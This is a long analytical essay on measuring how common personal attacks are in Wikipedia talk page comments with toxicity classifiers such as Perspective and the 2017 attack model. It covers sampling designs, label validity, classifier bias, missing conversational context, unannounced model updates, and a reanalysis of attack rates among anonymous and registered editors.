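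Suppose a collection of a million comments has the same proportions as the first invented set, so 30,000 comments score above 0.2 and 30% of those are attacks. Only about one in 1,000 of the other 970,000 is an attack. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about ten attacks, and the 95% interval around 1% would be about 0.6 points either way. If the researcher instead labels 300 comments from the high-scoring group and 700 from the rest, and weights each result by the size of its group, the interval shrinks to about 0.3 points either way. A random sample would need about 4,900 labels to do as well. (The split of 300 and 700 is close to what statisticians call Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to groups that are large or whose labels vary a lot.)

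One remaining weakness is that the 700 low-scoring comments would contain less than one attack on average, and each attack found there would represent nearly 1,400 others. If the sample contains none, the researcher will estimate 0.9% and may believe that the classifier missed nothing.

Dobi and colleagues sample this way every day at Pinterest. Their system picks each item with a probability based on how often people viewed it and on a risk score, and the calculation then divides by that probability. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but relying too heavily on the score made the interval almost three times as wide, because a few low-scoring violations got very large weights. When they made the simulated risk score much worse, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the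 truth and the interval grew by 63%. A bad score widens the interval here, whereas in the extrapolation methods it can produce a wrong number with a narrow interval. But an LLM supplies the labels, so the team still needs the correction for the LLM's errors.

### Combining machine and human labels

A classifier can also sharpen an estimate after the labelling. In *prediction-powered inference*, the researcher starts with the share of attacks in a random labelled sample and adjusts it for the luck of the draw. In the form that Fiedler uses,

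estimate = attack share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the collection − flagged share in the sample).

If the sample has a smaller share of flagged comments than the whole collection, it probably has too few attacks too, and the second term corrects for that. The researcher chooses λ (lambda) to make the variance small, so a useless classifier gets a λ near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. The method doesn't assume that error rates carry over from elsewhere, because the sample comes from the collection itself. The gain is modest when attacks are rare. In the first invented set, at a threshold of 0.4, 1,000 labels used this way are worth about 1,550 ordinary ones, compared with 4,900 when the scores guide the sampling.

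Fiedler compared prediction-powered estimates with the error-rate formula in a different setting, where one AI model grades the answers of two others. Measuring the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for the other requires fewer labels, but when the rates differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. In a test with real exam questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Prediction-powered estimates, which used labels for each model, performed much better in the simulations.

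Yeste and Rosso reached a similar result with text. Using annotated documents from each language to correct the classifier's estimate for that language, they detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for prevalence-matched counts. Adding the classifier reduced the typical error from 1.34 percentage points with the annotated documents alone to 0.94. The method needed about 20 annotated documents per group, and with six it did worse than simple counts.

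Other recent methods use the model to decide where to collect human labels. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, have an LLM judge every item and send people mainly the items whose human labels are hardest to predict. Their intervals stay valid however often the researcher checks them, so labelling can stop once the result is precise enough. To estimate people's preferences between chatbots to within about five percentage points, they needed about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed 1,100. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to questions on which people disagree, and collects more labels from the demographic groups whose judgments the LLM predicts worst. Both methods still need human labels, and *Benchmarking Debiasing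 Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that researchers have no formula for predicting when combining LLM and expert labels will work better than buying more expert labels.

The GitHub study mentioned earlier, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, corrected individual labels instead of the total. A small LLM labelled each of the 124,757 conversations as toxic or not and rated it on eight features, such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second model, trained on 898 conversations that people had labelled, used these ratings to pick out 1,874 conversations (1.5%) that the LLM had probably got wrong. Two of the researchers read them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic. This raised the number of toxic conversations by about 17%, from 805 to 946.

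The researchers also checked a sample of 5,000 conversations that the second model had not picked out. Of the 4,800 that the LLM had labeled harmless, 4 were toxic, and of the 200 that it had labeled toxic, 7 were harmless. From these rates they estimate that 129 wrong labels remain and that 99.90% of all labels are correct, but they leave the count at 946.

Correcting the count with the same figures adds about 102 toxic conversations that the study still counts as harmless and removes about 27 harmless ones that it still counts as toxic. This raises the total to about 1,020 and the share of toxic conversations from 0.76% to 0.82%. Using the study's own 95% interval for missed conversations, the total lies between about 950 and 1,180, which puts the published count at the very bottom of the range. The range is wide because the estimate of 102 depends on only four conversations. The published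 count could be even further below the true total, since the reviewers were judging whether the LLM's label was correct, and seeing that label may have made them more likely to agree with it.

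## The argument that the scores are not a sound measure of personal attacks

The equal-error threshold, the high threshold and the corrected count all treat the majority judgment of crowd workers as the truth, and differ only in how they handle a classifier's departures from it. Some researchers object to the labels themselves. If the workers judged something other than personal attacks, or lacked information that any reader of the talk page would have, then even a count that matches their labels perfectly is not a sound measure of personal attacks.

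Hartmann and colleagues make the fullest case of this kind, in a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 50 of the papers, researchers used it to measure online discussion, as the Wikipedia studies do. The rest used it as a baseline for other classifiers (83), to test language models (61) or to filter training text (29), or were critiques (18). Hartmann and colleagues apply a standard from the social sciences, which requires researchers to define a loose concept such as abuse explicitly, build an instrument to measure what the definition describes, and defend both steps with evidence. They conclude that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play. They ran no accuracy tests of their own, so their case depends on the experiments they cite. Some of these experiments bear on any classifier trained on crowd labels, including the 2017 attack model, and others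 only on Perspective.

### Toxic comments that attack nobody

A personal attack has a target, but Jigsaw's definition of toxicity doesn't mention whom a comment is directed at. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares common definitions of hateful, offensive and toxic language and sorts their elements into features of the comment, the author's intention and the effect on the audience. Jigsaw's definition depends mostly on the effect on the audience.

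They then looked at how people apply such definitions, using 3,481 comments on political news, each judged by five crowd workers for all three qualities. Tone, sarcasm, name-calling and the person a comment was aimed at all affected the labels, whether or not the definition mentioned them. They conclude that nobody can assume a model detects the concept it is named for. Half the comments were chosen because classifiers had scored them as likely to be harmful, and none came from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't show how much toxicity and personal attacks differ on talk pages.

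A pilot for the survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* gives a rough idea of how far toxicity overlaps with personal attacks. It asked 79 people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, 19% mentioned profanity, and about 10% mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments. Most people's idea of toxicity therefore includes personal attacks, but for some it also includes ordinary bad behaviour on a talk page. In the main survey, raters agreed even less about the kind of toxicity than about its presence. Among comments that all five raters called toxic, all five chose the same categories (insult, threat, profanity and so on) for only 0.4%. Raters could tick several categories, so a perfect match was unlikely, but the result suggests that insults may be hard to pick out from a set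 of toxic comments.

When the mismatch is large, no threshold can fix it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility, and found a best F1 of 0.33 at any threshold. They also question whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on the site. Wikipedia may be different, because the editors who lost active days in the study by Smirnov and colleagues had received toxic comments on their own pages. However, that study used Perspective to decide which comments were toxic.

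The 2017 attack model avoids most of this objection because its workers answered a question about personal attacks and harassment.

### Harmless sentences that name an identity

A classifier can give harmless comments high toxicity scores even when its training labels are accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) reported that early models trained on Wikipedia talk page comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data of 127,820 comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The models learned this real pattern in how people used the word on Wikipedia and applied it to people describing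 themselves.

The team listed 51 identity terms and added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages containing the most affected of these terms. They assumed that article text is harmless, and people who checked 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 article passages chosen at random.

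To test the result, they filled sentence templates with identity terms. Half of the 77,000 resulting sentences were harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all …"). An unbiased model would have the same false-positive rate for every term, so their measure adds up the gaps:

false-positive equality difference = Σ |*f* − *f*ₜ|,

where *f* is the rate for all the harmless sentences and *f*ₜ the rate for those containing the term *t*. A similar sum measures the gaps in missed toxic sentences.

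| Training data | Sum of false-positive gaps | Sum of false-negative gaps | AUC on the template sentences | AUC on ordinary test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments only | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Passages with identity terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The targeted passages reduced the false-positive gaps by 29%, while the random ones did not help. The sums of these gaps probably cover all ten training runs of each model, since 51 gaps between 0 and 1 can't add up to 74 in a single run. If so, the false-positive rate for a typical term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and about 10 points away after it, so most of the bias remained.

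The last column of the table matters most for counting attacks. The biased and the improved models did equally well on ordinary test comments, so a check against held-out crowd labels would not have revealed the bias. (Dixon and colleagues set their thresholds by the "equal error rate". If they meant this in the biometric sense, their thresholds were lower than the equal-error threshold, which would flag fewer of the harmless sentences.)

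Later studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective still flagged too much LGBTQ+ content and African-American English, and missed much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far lower than survey participants did, and found that 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

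### Whose judgment the labels record

The 2017 workers disagreed considerably (alpha = 0.45), and a majority vote corrects for that only if the disagreement is random. The survey tested whether disagreement about toxicity depends on who the raters are. It had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment.

All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This exaggerates how often people disagree about ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately collected comments that people were likely to dispute. A fifth of the sample was drawn from comments with Perspective scores between 0.7 and 0.8, where a pilot had found little agreement. Raters would agree far more often about comments on a Wikipedia talk page, where nearly all are plainly harmless.

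The way disagreement varied with people's traits is stronger evidence. The researchers estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.33 times as high for parents. People who had seen others being targeted had 0.78 times the odds of those who had not, perhaps because they had got used to it. Men and women did not differ significantly.

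These differences can change a majority vote. Suppose each of ten workers has an even chance of calling a borderline comment an attack. At least six will do so 38% of the time. If the workers come from a group whose odds are 1.64 times as high, each has a 62% chance, and at least six will do so 68% of the time. Adding more workers from the same group would only make the vote more likely to match that group's majority view. The make-up of the 2017 workforce is unknown, so its votes may differ in this way from those of Wikipedia editors, especially editors who had been harassed.

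The survey also tested setting a separate threshold for each person. A single threshold for everyone predicted which comments people didn't want to see with an accuracy of only 0.37, while personal thresholds averaged 0.68. But each participant rated 20 comments, and the researchers seem to have set each personal threshold and measured its accuracy on the same comments, which would inflate the result. For more than a fifth of participants, the best threshold was 0, so the scores didn't help separate the comments they wanted to see from those they didn't.

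Hartmann and colleagues recommend that toxicity scores reflect how far people agree about a comment. The 2017 model's scores already do this, but they can't show which workers would consider a comment an attack.

### Comments without their conversation

The 2017 workers saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, as Perspective's raters did. Wikipedia editors read comments as replies, and the comment being answered can change a reply's meaning. "Great argument!" looks like praise on its own, but not as a reply to a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

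Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested whether context changes how people judge comments on Wikipedia talk pages. Two separate groups of crowd workers judged 250 random replies of 10 to 400 characters, with three judgments per reply from each group. One group saw only the reply, and the other also saw the preceding comment and the title of the discussion. The first group judged 11 replies toxic (4.4%) and the second 16 (6.4%). The groups' labels differed for 13 replies, of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it.

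This small experiment is weak evidence. A coin tossed 13 times would give at least nine heads about 13% of the time, so the direction of the changes could be due to chance. The experiment also had no second group that read the replies alone, so some of the 13 changes may come from the ordinary disagreement between any two sets of three workers.

A larger experiment, with 20,000 random comments, provides stronger evidence. Workers judged half of the comments alone and the other half with the preceding comment and the title. They rated 59 of the 10,000 comments shown alone as toxic (0.6%), compared with 151 of the 10,000 shown with context (1.5%). The difference is about six times its standard error, although the two groups of workers may also have differed in other ways.

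Suppose two researchers apply the equal-error threshold to the same scores, one using labels made without context and the other using labels made with it. The first will flag about 0.6% of comments and the second about 1.5%. Each count will agree with its own labels, but the second will be two and a half times the first, a much larger difference than the error of about 15% that Wulczyn and colleagues' threshold could have added to their total. Their 0.9% can't be multiplied by 2.5, because they asked about attacks instead of toxicity and didn't restrict their sample to short replies. But the measured prevalence of attacks on Wikipedia clearly depends on what the judges were allowed to read.

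Context had the opposite effect on news sites. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments that ten people each had already judged alone, and had five new people judge each one with the preceding comment in view. The share of people who called the comment toxic fell for 24% of comments, rose for 10% and stayed the same for 66%. When the share was converted to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of the labels didn't change. Xenos and colleagues nonetheless describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia experiment. The difference may arise because context excuses more comments on news sites and exposes more sarcasm on talk pages, or because the news study used different raters for the judgments with context. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

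Giving a classifier the context of a comment doesn't always improve it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues built several classifiers that used the preceding comment and found no consistent gain. They attribute this to the small number of comments whose meaning depends on context, which leaves a model few examples to learn from. In the news study, adding the preceding comment to the text sent to Perspective did reduce its errors, but only among comments whose toxicity changed noticeably with context.

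### Scores for German text

Nogara and colleagues compared 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with their English translations. Perspective typically scored the German version higher, with a median difference of 0.085. For Italian tweets the difference was close to zero. A translation program might soften swearwords, so the team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

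The scores look faulty. In a sample of tweets from 11 European countries, ten exact values made up more than 10% of the scores for German-speaking countries, while the scores for other countries were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues found no letters or words that explained this. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones and showed the same spikes, so the problem isn't limited to Twitter.

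They name Smirnov and colleagues' Wikipedia study as one that the bias might affect. The published figures don't show an obvious effect. German Wikipedia had about 2.4 editors with a toxic comment per 1,000 comments, compared with 2.2 in English and 2.7 in Italian. A bias as large as the one on Twitter should have made the German figure stand out, unless German talk pages are much more polite or the study used a less biased version of Perspective. The number of editors with a toxic comment is also only a rough guide to the number of toxic comments.

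A researcher with labelled German comments could correct the total by setting a separate threshold for German. The language bias is therefore an objection to using one threshold for several languages, as Smirnov and colleagues did, not to the equal-error threshold itself.

### Retraining without notice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's unannounced updates changed its scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The published scores date from before September 2020. When the team rescored the same texts in February 2023, the number of openings scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and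 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

The changes also altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark less than six months old, had ranked 37 models by how often they produced toxic text, using scores collected when each model joined. After rescoring, 13 models had different results and 24 changed places, with one rising from 35th to 23rd.

A Wikipedia researcher who scored comments from 2015 with one version of the classifier and comments from 2020 with another could easily report a fall in toxicity that came entirely from the change of version. In the rescored collection, the distribution of severe toxicity scores shifted more than that of general toxicity scores (0.153 compared with 0.097), so a threshold borrowed from a study of severe toxicity may go out of date sooner than one for general toxicity.

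While the service is running, a researcher can easily correct for retraining by scoring the whole corpus at once, rescoring the labelled sample at the same time, and setting the threshold again. Old results are harder to check, because the version of the model that produced them no longer exists. The 2017 attack model doesn't have this problem, since its data and code are public and anyone can train it again.

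### What can be said for the scores

The 2017 attack model was trained only on Wikipedia talk page comments, and Perspective's training data included many of them, so unfamiliar slang should cause fewer errors on Wikipedia than on 4chan. But the bias against identity terms also came from Wikipedia comments, and training on them doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary replies. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested Perspective on the random talk page comments that workers had judged in context and measured an AUC of 79, far below the 97 that Smirnov and colleagues reported for English.

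A classifier with an AUC of 79 would flag comments very poorly. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments followed bell curves of equal width, precision and recall at the equal-error threshold would be only about 14%. The bell-curve assumption is pessimistic, since it gives 49% for the 2017 model, which reached 63%. The AUC is also uncertain, because each test included only about 30 toxic comments out of about 2,000. Still, it is the only figure here for Perspective on random talk page comments labeled in context, and it doesn't support the view that Wikipedia comments are easy for Perspective to classify.

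Jigsaw deserves credit for its openness. Its staff published the finding about "I am a gay man", and the company later ran a public competition to reduce such bias, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. They also acknowledge a "visibility bias". Jigsaw released training data, model descriptions and tests of its own failures for critics to examine, while the makers of closed competitors published nothing comparable, so the number of known faults is not evidence that Perspective was worse than other tools. In one study of real tweets, it detected hate speech badly but still did better than the academic models.

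The objections are also weaker if the researcher describes the result accurately. The 2017 study estimated the share of comments that most crowd workers, reading each one alone, would call a personal attack or harassment. The missing context and the unknown make-up of the workers make this estimate a poor substitute for the share that Wikipedia editors would recognise as attacks, but they don't make the estimate itself wrong. The trend over time may still hold if the gap between the two shares stayed about the same from year to year, but the published labels are not enough to check this.

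### After Perspective closes

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and the company won't help users move to another one. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored about 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets on six of Perspective's attributes and released the results. The texts include 159,117 comments from the Wikipedia Detox collection, the 89,483 template sentences for identity terms, and 2,169 texts from *Conversations Gone Awry*, a study of how discussions turn hostile. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original sources. Perspective never provided version numbers, so the archive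 records the date of each request instead.

The archive preserves one summer's version of Perspective. A researcher can use it to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same comments, but can't recover the version that Hua and colleagues used in 2018. It also covers far fewer comments than the 57 million that Smirnov and colleagues scored, so nobody will be able to repeat that analysis with Perspective itself.

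The obvious replacements for Perspective avoid some of these objections. Researchers can download and keep the weights of Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, so nobody can change the model without their knowledge. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because the company can replace the model without changing its name.

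Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are language models that take a written policy as part of their input, so a researcher could in principle give them Wikipedia's rules on personal attacks, along with the preceding comments. That would address both the mismatch between toxicity and attacks and the missing context. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that researchers seldom keep track of prompt versions. They find no available classifier that both stays fixed and has a clear definition of what it measures. Some language models may also have learned Perspective's errors, because companies including Google used it to remove supposedly toxic text from training data.

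Early tests of language models as judges gave mixed results. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes a test in which proprietary models detected toxic content with 70% to 73% accuracy, well ahead of Perspective, while the open model Llama 2 reached 63%. If a judge wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless talk page comments, the share it flagged would be more than 25 times the prevalence of attacks. Those models are now old, and the newer open model in the GitHub study described earlier raised no false alarms in its test, though it missed many toxic conversations.

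It is less clear that a better definition in the prompt leads to better verdicts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation models and four general language models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. People from those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No model agreed with them reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of the two uses to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The posts were few and chosen to be difficult, and the general models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind today's best. Talk pages pose a similar problem, though, because editors of an article about a slur have to write the word to discuss it.

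For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated open models whose version and prompt the researcher reports. The Wikipedia comments in their archive already have human labels from their original release, so they are a convenient test for any replacement. But the workers who labeled them saw each comment alone, so a language model given the whole discussion could be marked wrong for detecting an insult the workers couldn't see.

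## Whether the errors still cancel in other groups and other collections

If a researcher accepts the crowd workers' labels despite their limits and only wants to reproduce their totals, the equal-error threshold works for a collection like the one used to set it. But Wulczyn and colleagues also used their threshold to compare groups of editors, and Hua and colleagues set a threshold on one collection of comments to label another. In both cases, the errors may no longer cancel.

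### What the 2017 threshold does to other groups

With the published recall of 0.63 and false-positive rate of 0.0034, the formula behind the adjusted count becomes

flagged share = 0.0034 + 0.6266 × prevalence.

The table applies the equal-error threshold to groups with different shares of attacks, assuming that the classifier has the same error rates in all of them.

| True share of attacks in the group | Flagged share | Error in the count |
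|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34% | all flags are false alarms |
| 0.3% | 0.53% | 76% too high |
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 31% too high |
| 0.91% | 0.91% | none |
| 2% | 1.59% | 20% too low |
| 5% | 3.47% | 31% too low |

The count is right only for a group in which about 0.9% of comments are attacks. The classifier flags 0.34% of harmless comments, so apart from chance, no group's flagged share can be lower than that, even if the group has no attacks.

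Measured differences between groups shrink to about 63% of their true size. If attacks rose by a third from one year to the next, from 0.9% to 1.2% of comments, the flagged share would rise by only about a fifth, from 0.90% to 1.09%. Ratios can shrink more. A group with ten times the attack rate of another (1% against 0.1%) would have only 2.4 times the flagged share, because most flags in the group with fewer attacks would be false alarms.

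A higher threshold would lower the floor of 0.34%, but it would also lower recall and so shrink the differences further.

### Shrinkage measured against expert labels

Yeste and Rosso could measure how much the differences between groups shrink, because experts had labelled every sentence in their test for human values. The news articles and manifestos were in nine languages, which gave 684 comparisons (36 pairs of languages for each of 19 values). Prevalence-matched thresholds got the corpus total almost exactly right but shrank the differences between languages to 58% of their size on average, so a difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 6. The total for a single language was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

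None of the supervised classifiers tested produced a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. The counts failed to show real differences between groups far more often than they showed the wrong group ahead.

The language results are weaker because a different team annotated each language. The teams labeled only 30% of the French and English sentences as carrying a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones, and some of that gap must come from differences in how the teams labeled. A classifier can't reproduce a difference that isn't in the text, so part of the measured shrinkage may not come from its errors.

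The differences between manifestos and news shrank only to 96% of their true size. The classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. It found 55% of the real appeals to concern for others' welfare in manifestos but only 41% in news, and it also raised more false alarms in manifestos, where such appeals are more common. The extra flags increased the measured difference by about as much as the formula predicts it should shrink. Yeste and Rosso found the same tendency across the 19 values, and they warn that it isn't guaranteed to offset the shrinkage in another corpus.

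The difference between two groups of Wikipedia editors in the share of comments flagged as attacks could understate the true difference or be about right, depending on how the classifier's errors differ between the groups.

### Anonymous and registered editors

Wulczyn and colleagues counted 2,023,559 Wikipedia comments from registered accounts in 2015 and 191,460 from anonymous editors, whom the site identified by IP address. Anonymous comments were therefore 8.6% of the total. (The paper gives 9.6%, which doesn't match these counts.) The classifier flagged 3.1% of the anonymous comments and 0.5% of the registered ones. The researchers concluded that anonymous comments were six times as likely to be attacks, but that anonymous editors were responsible for less than half of all attacks.

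The second conclusion is one of the study's main findings and appears in its abstract. The Wikimedia Foundation said in a blog post about the research that registered users made 67% of attacks, and that this contradicted a widespread assumption about anonymous contributors. The share in the 2015 figures is slightly lower, between 63% and 65%.

The prevalence of attacks in both groups is far from the 0.9% at which the errors cancel. The adjusted count gives a prevalence of (0.031 − 0.0034) / 0.6266, or 4.4%, for anonymous editors. For registered editors, the same adjustment to the rounded figure of 0.5% gives 0.26%, which would make anonymous comments 17 times as likely to be attacks.

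That ratio is too high because of rounding. Flagged shares of exactly 3.1% and 0.5% would give 0.72% for all comments, but Wulczyn and colleagues report 0.8%. For the total to round to 0.8%, the registered share must have been between about 0.52% and 0.55%. This small difference matters because the registered share is so close to the floor. If the registered share is 0.53%, the corrected prevalence for registered editors is 0.30%. Across the range that rounding allows, the ratio is between about 13 and 15.

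The correction also reverses the conclusion about who makes most attacks. Anonymous editors wrote about 5,900 of the 16,700 flagged comments, or 36%, but after the correction they account for about 8,400 of 14,600 attacks, or 58% (between 54% and 59%, allowing for rounding). Most of the change comes from registered editors, who wrote so many harmless comments that even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms. By this calculation, about 6,900 of their 10,700 flagged comments were harmless, so precision was 36% for registered editors, compared with 90% for anonymous ones.

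### How firm the reversal is

The correction relies on a false-positive rate estimated from few false alarms. *model based inference*, the project notebook that produced the published error figures, prints rates that fit 54 false alarms among 15,789 harmless comments and 94 attacks caught out of 148. The notebook loads the character-based logistic regression, so the published threshold and error rates evidently belong to that model, not the neural network that did slightly better in the comparison of eight models. With only 54 false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.25% to 0.43%. Anonymous editors would account for 49% of attacks at the low end of that interval and 72% at the high end.

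The uncertainty about recall matters much less here. If recall is the same in both groups, it changes both corrected figures by the same factor, so the ratio and the anonymous share stay the same.

A larger doubt is whether the error rates are the same in both groups. Registered editors' attacks may be harder to catch, for example because experienced editors insult one another in more careful language. False alarms may also be rarer among registered editors, because anonymous visitors probably write more crude jokes and vandalism, which can resemble an attack without being aimed at anyone. The table shows the effect of moderate differences of both kinds.

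| Assumption | Attacks among registered editors' comments | Attacks among anonymous editors' comments | Ratio | Anonymous share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged shares are correct as they stand | 0.53% | 3.1% | 5.8 | 36% |
| Recall 0.63 and false-positive rate 0.34% in both groups | 0.30% | 4.4% | 14.5 | 58% |
| Registered: recall 0.60, false-positive rate 0.27%. Anonymous: recall 0.68, false-positive rate 1.1% | 0.44% | 3.0% | 6.9 | 39% |

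The error rates in the last row are invented, but they fit the published evidence as well as those in the second row do. Combined, the two groups have a recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.34%, the values Wulczyn and colleagues measured. With the invented rates, the ratio is close to the published six, and registered editors again make most of the attacks.

False alarms affect the result more than missed attacks. If recall is 0.63 in both groups, false-positive rates of 0.30% for registered editors and 0.73% for anonymous ones would be enough for each group to have made half of the attacks. Yeste and Rosso's classifier had a similar gap in false-positive rates between manifestos and news, so adjusted counts made the differences between them far too large. The ratio of 14.5 may be exaggerated for the same reason.

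Anonymous comments were much more likely to be attacks than registered ones under all three assumptions. It remains unclear whether anonymous editors made most of the attacks, and the flagged shares aren't enough to determine this.

### The authors' check on subgroups

Wulczyn and colleagues recognised that a threshold that works for a random sample might not work for parts of it. They grouped their test comments separately by type of talk page, by year, by whether the author was logged in, by how many days the author had been active, and by whether the comment contained "thank". For each group they plotted the attack rate estimated from the crowd workers' labels and from the classifier, each with a 95% interval. They concluded that the classifier's results for subgroups were in line with the workers'.

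According to the notebook, the test set held 8,648 randomly sampled comments, slightly more than a proportional split would have given. The workers judged 82 of them (0.95%) to be attacks. The classifier, using a threshold of 0.408 set on the development set, flagged 92 (1.06%). That is 12% more than the workers found, but the classifier's rate is within the interval around the workers' rate, 0.76% to 1.18%.

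The intervals for the subgroups must be wider because each group contains fewer attacks. The figure plots them without listing their values, but their width can be estimated. The table shows what the check would have found if anonymous editors wrote 8.6% of the test comments, as they did in 2015, if 4.4% of these were attacks, and if the classifier made errors at the same rates in both groups.

| | Anonymous editors | Registered editors |
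|---|---|---|
| Test comments | 748 | 7,900 |
| Attacks by the workers' labels | 33 (4.4%) | 49 (0.62%) |
| 95% interval around the workers' rate | 2.9% to 5.9% | 0.45% to 0.79% |
| Comments the classifier would flag | 23 (3.1%) | 58 (0.73%) |

The classifier's rates are inside the workers' intervals in both columns, even though it finds almost a third too few attacks by anonymous editors. The check would therefore probably have come out well whether or not the difference between the groups had shrunk. (Registered editors have a higher attack rate in this example than in the corrected figures for 2015, because the test comments come from all twelve years and attacks were more common in them.)

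Comparing two separate intervals is also a lenient test because it ignores which comments the workers and the classifier disagreed on. In the example, the classifier would miss about 12 attacks by anonymous editors and wrongly flag only two or three of their harmless comments. That imbalance would be unlikely if the errors cancelled, but it isn't visible in a plot of overlapping intervals.

The check on years was coarser still, because the notebook divides the comments into only two periods, before 2010 and from 2010 onwards. If each period contained about 41 attacks, the interval around a rate of 0.95% would run from roughly 0.7% to 1.2%. The check can rule out a large drift in the classifier's errors between the two periods, but it can't validate comparisons between single years.

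Splitting comments by whether they contain "thank" is a good choice because the classifier uses that word. People rarely thank and attack someone in the same comment, so the group with "thank" should have a very low attack rate, and a fixed false-positive rate would make the classifier's estimate visibly too high. But if "thank" lowers the score, harmless comments containing it will cause fewer false positives than usual, and the estimate may be about right. An accurate estimate would show that error rates differ between groups in a way that helps, and it would be a poor guide to groups that no single word defines.

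The notebook also tests calibration as an alternative to a threshold. Averaging the raw scores gives 6.9%, more than seven times the workers' rate, presumably because nearly every harmless comment scores a little above zero. Two methods of calibrating the scores on the development set lower the average to 1.09% and 1.15%, about as good as the threshold's 1.06%. The test doesn't show which method compares groups better. In Yeste and Rosso's study, averaging calibrated probabilities gave excellent totals but shrank the differences between languages to 37% of their size, a worse result than the thresholds gave.

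### What a recount of the labels would settle

The project released its labelled comments as *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, so anyone can check the comparison between anonymous and registered editors without collecting new data. The simplest check is to count, without using the classifier, how many of the roughly 340 attacks in the random sample came from anonymous editors. That would give their share of all attacks from 2004 to 2015 to within about five percentage points. A result of 40% or 60% would be far enough from half to show which group made most of the attacks over the whole period.

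The sample would not settle the question for 2015 alone. If it reflects the corpus, only about 1,300 of its comments date from that year, and about ten of those would be attacks. The share of anonymous attackers may have changed over time, so the answer for all twelve years may not hold for 2015.

A second check would be to count the classifier's errors on anonymous comments. The development and test sets together contain 15,937 random comments that the classifier had not seen in training, and about 1,400 of them would be anonymous if the proportion was the same as in 2015. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the classifier should miss about 22 attacks and raise about 4 false alarms among these anonymous comments. Under the other assumption in the table, it should miss about 13 and raise about 15. Even this small sample would probably show which assumption is closer to the truth.

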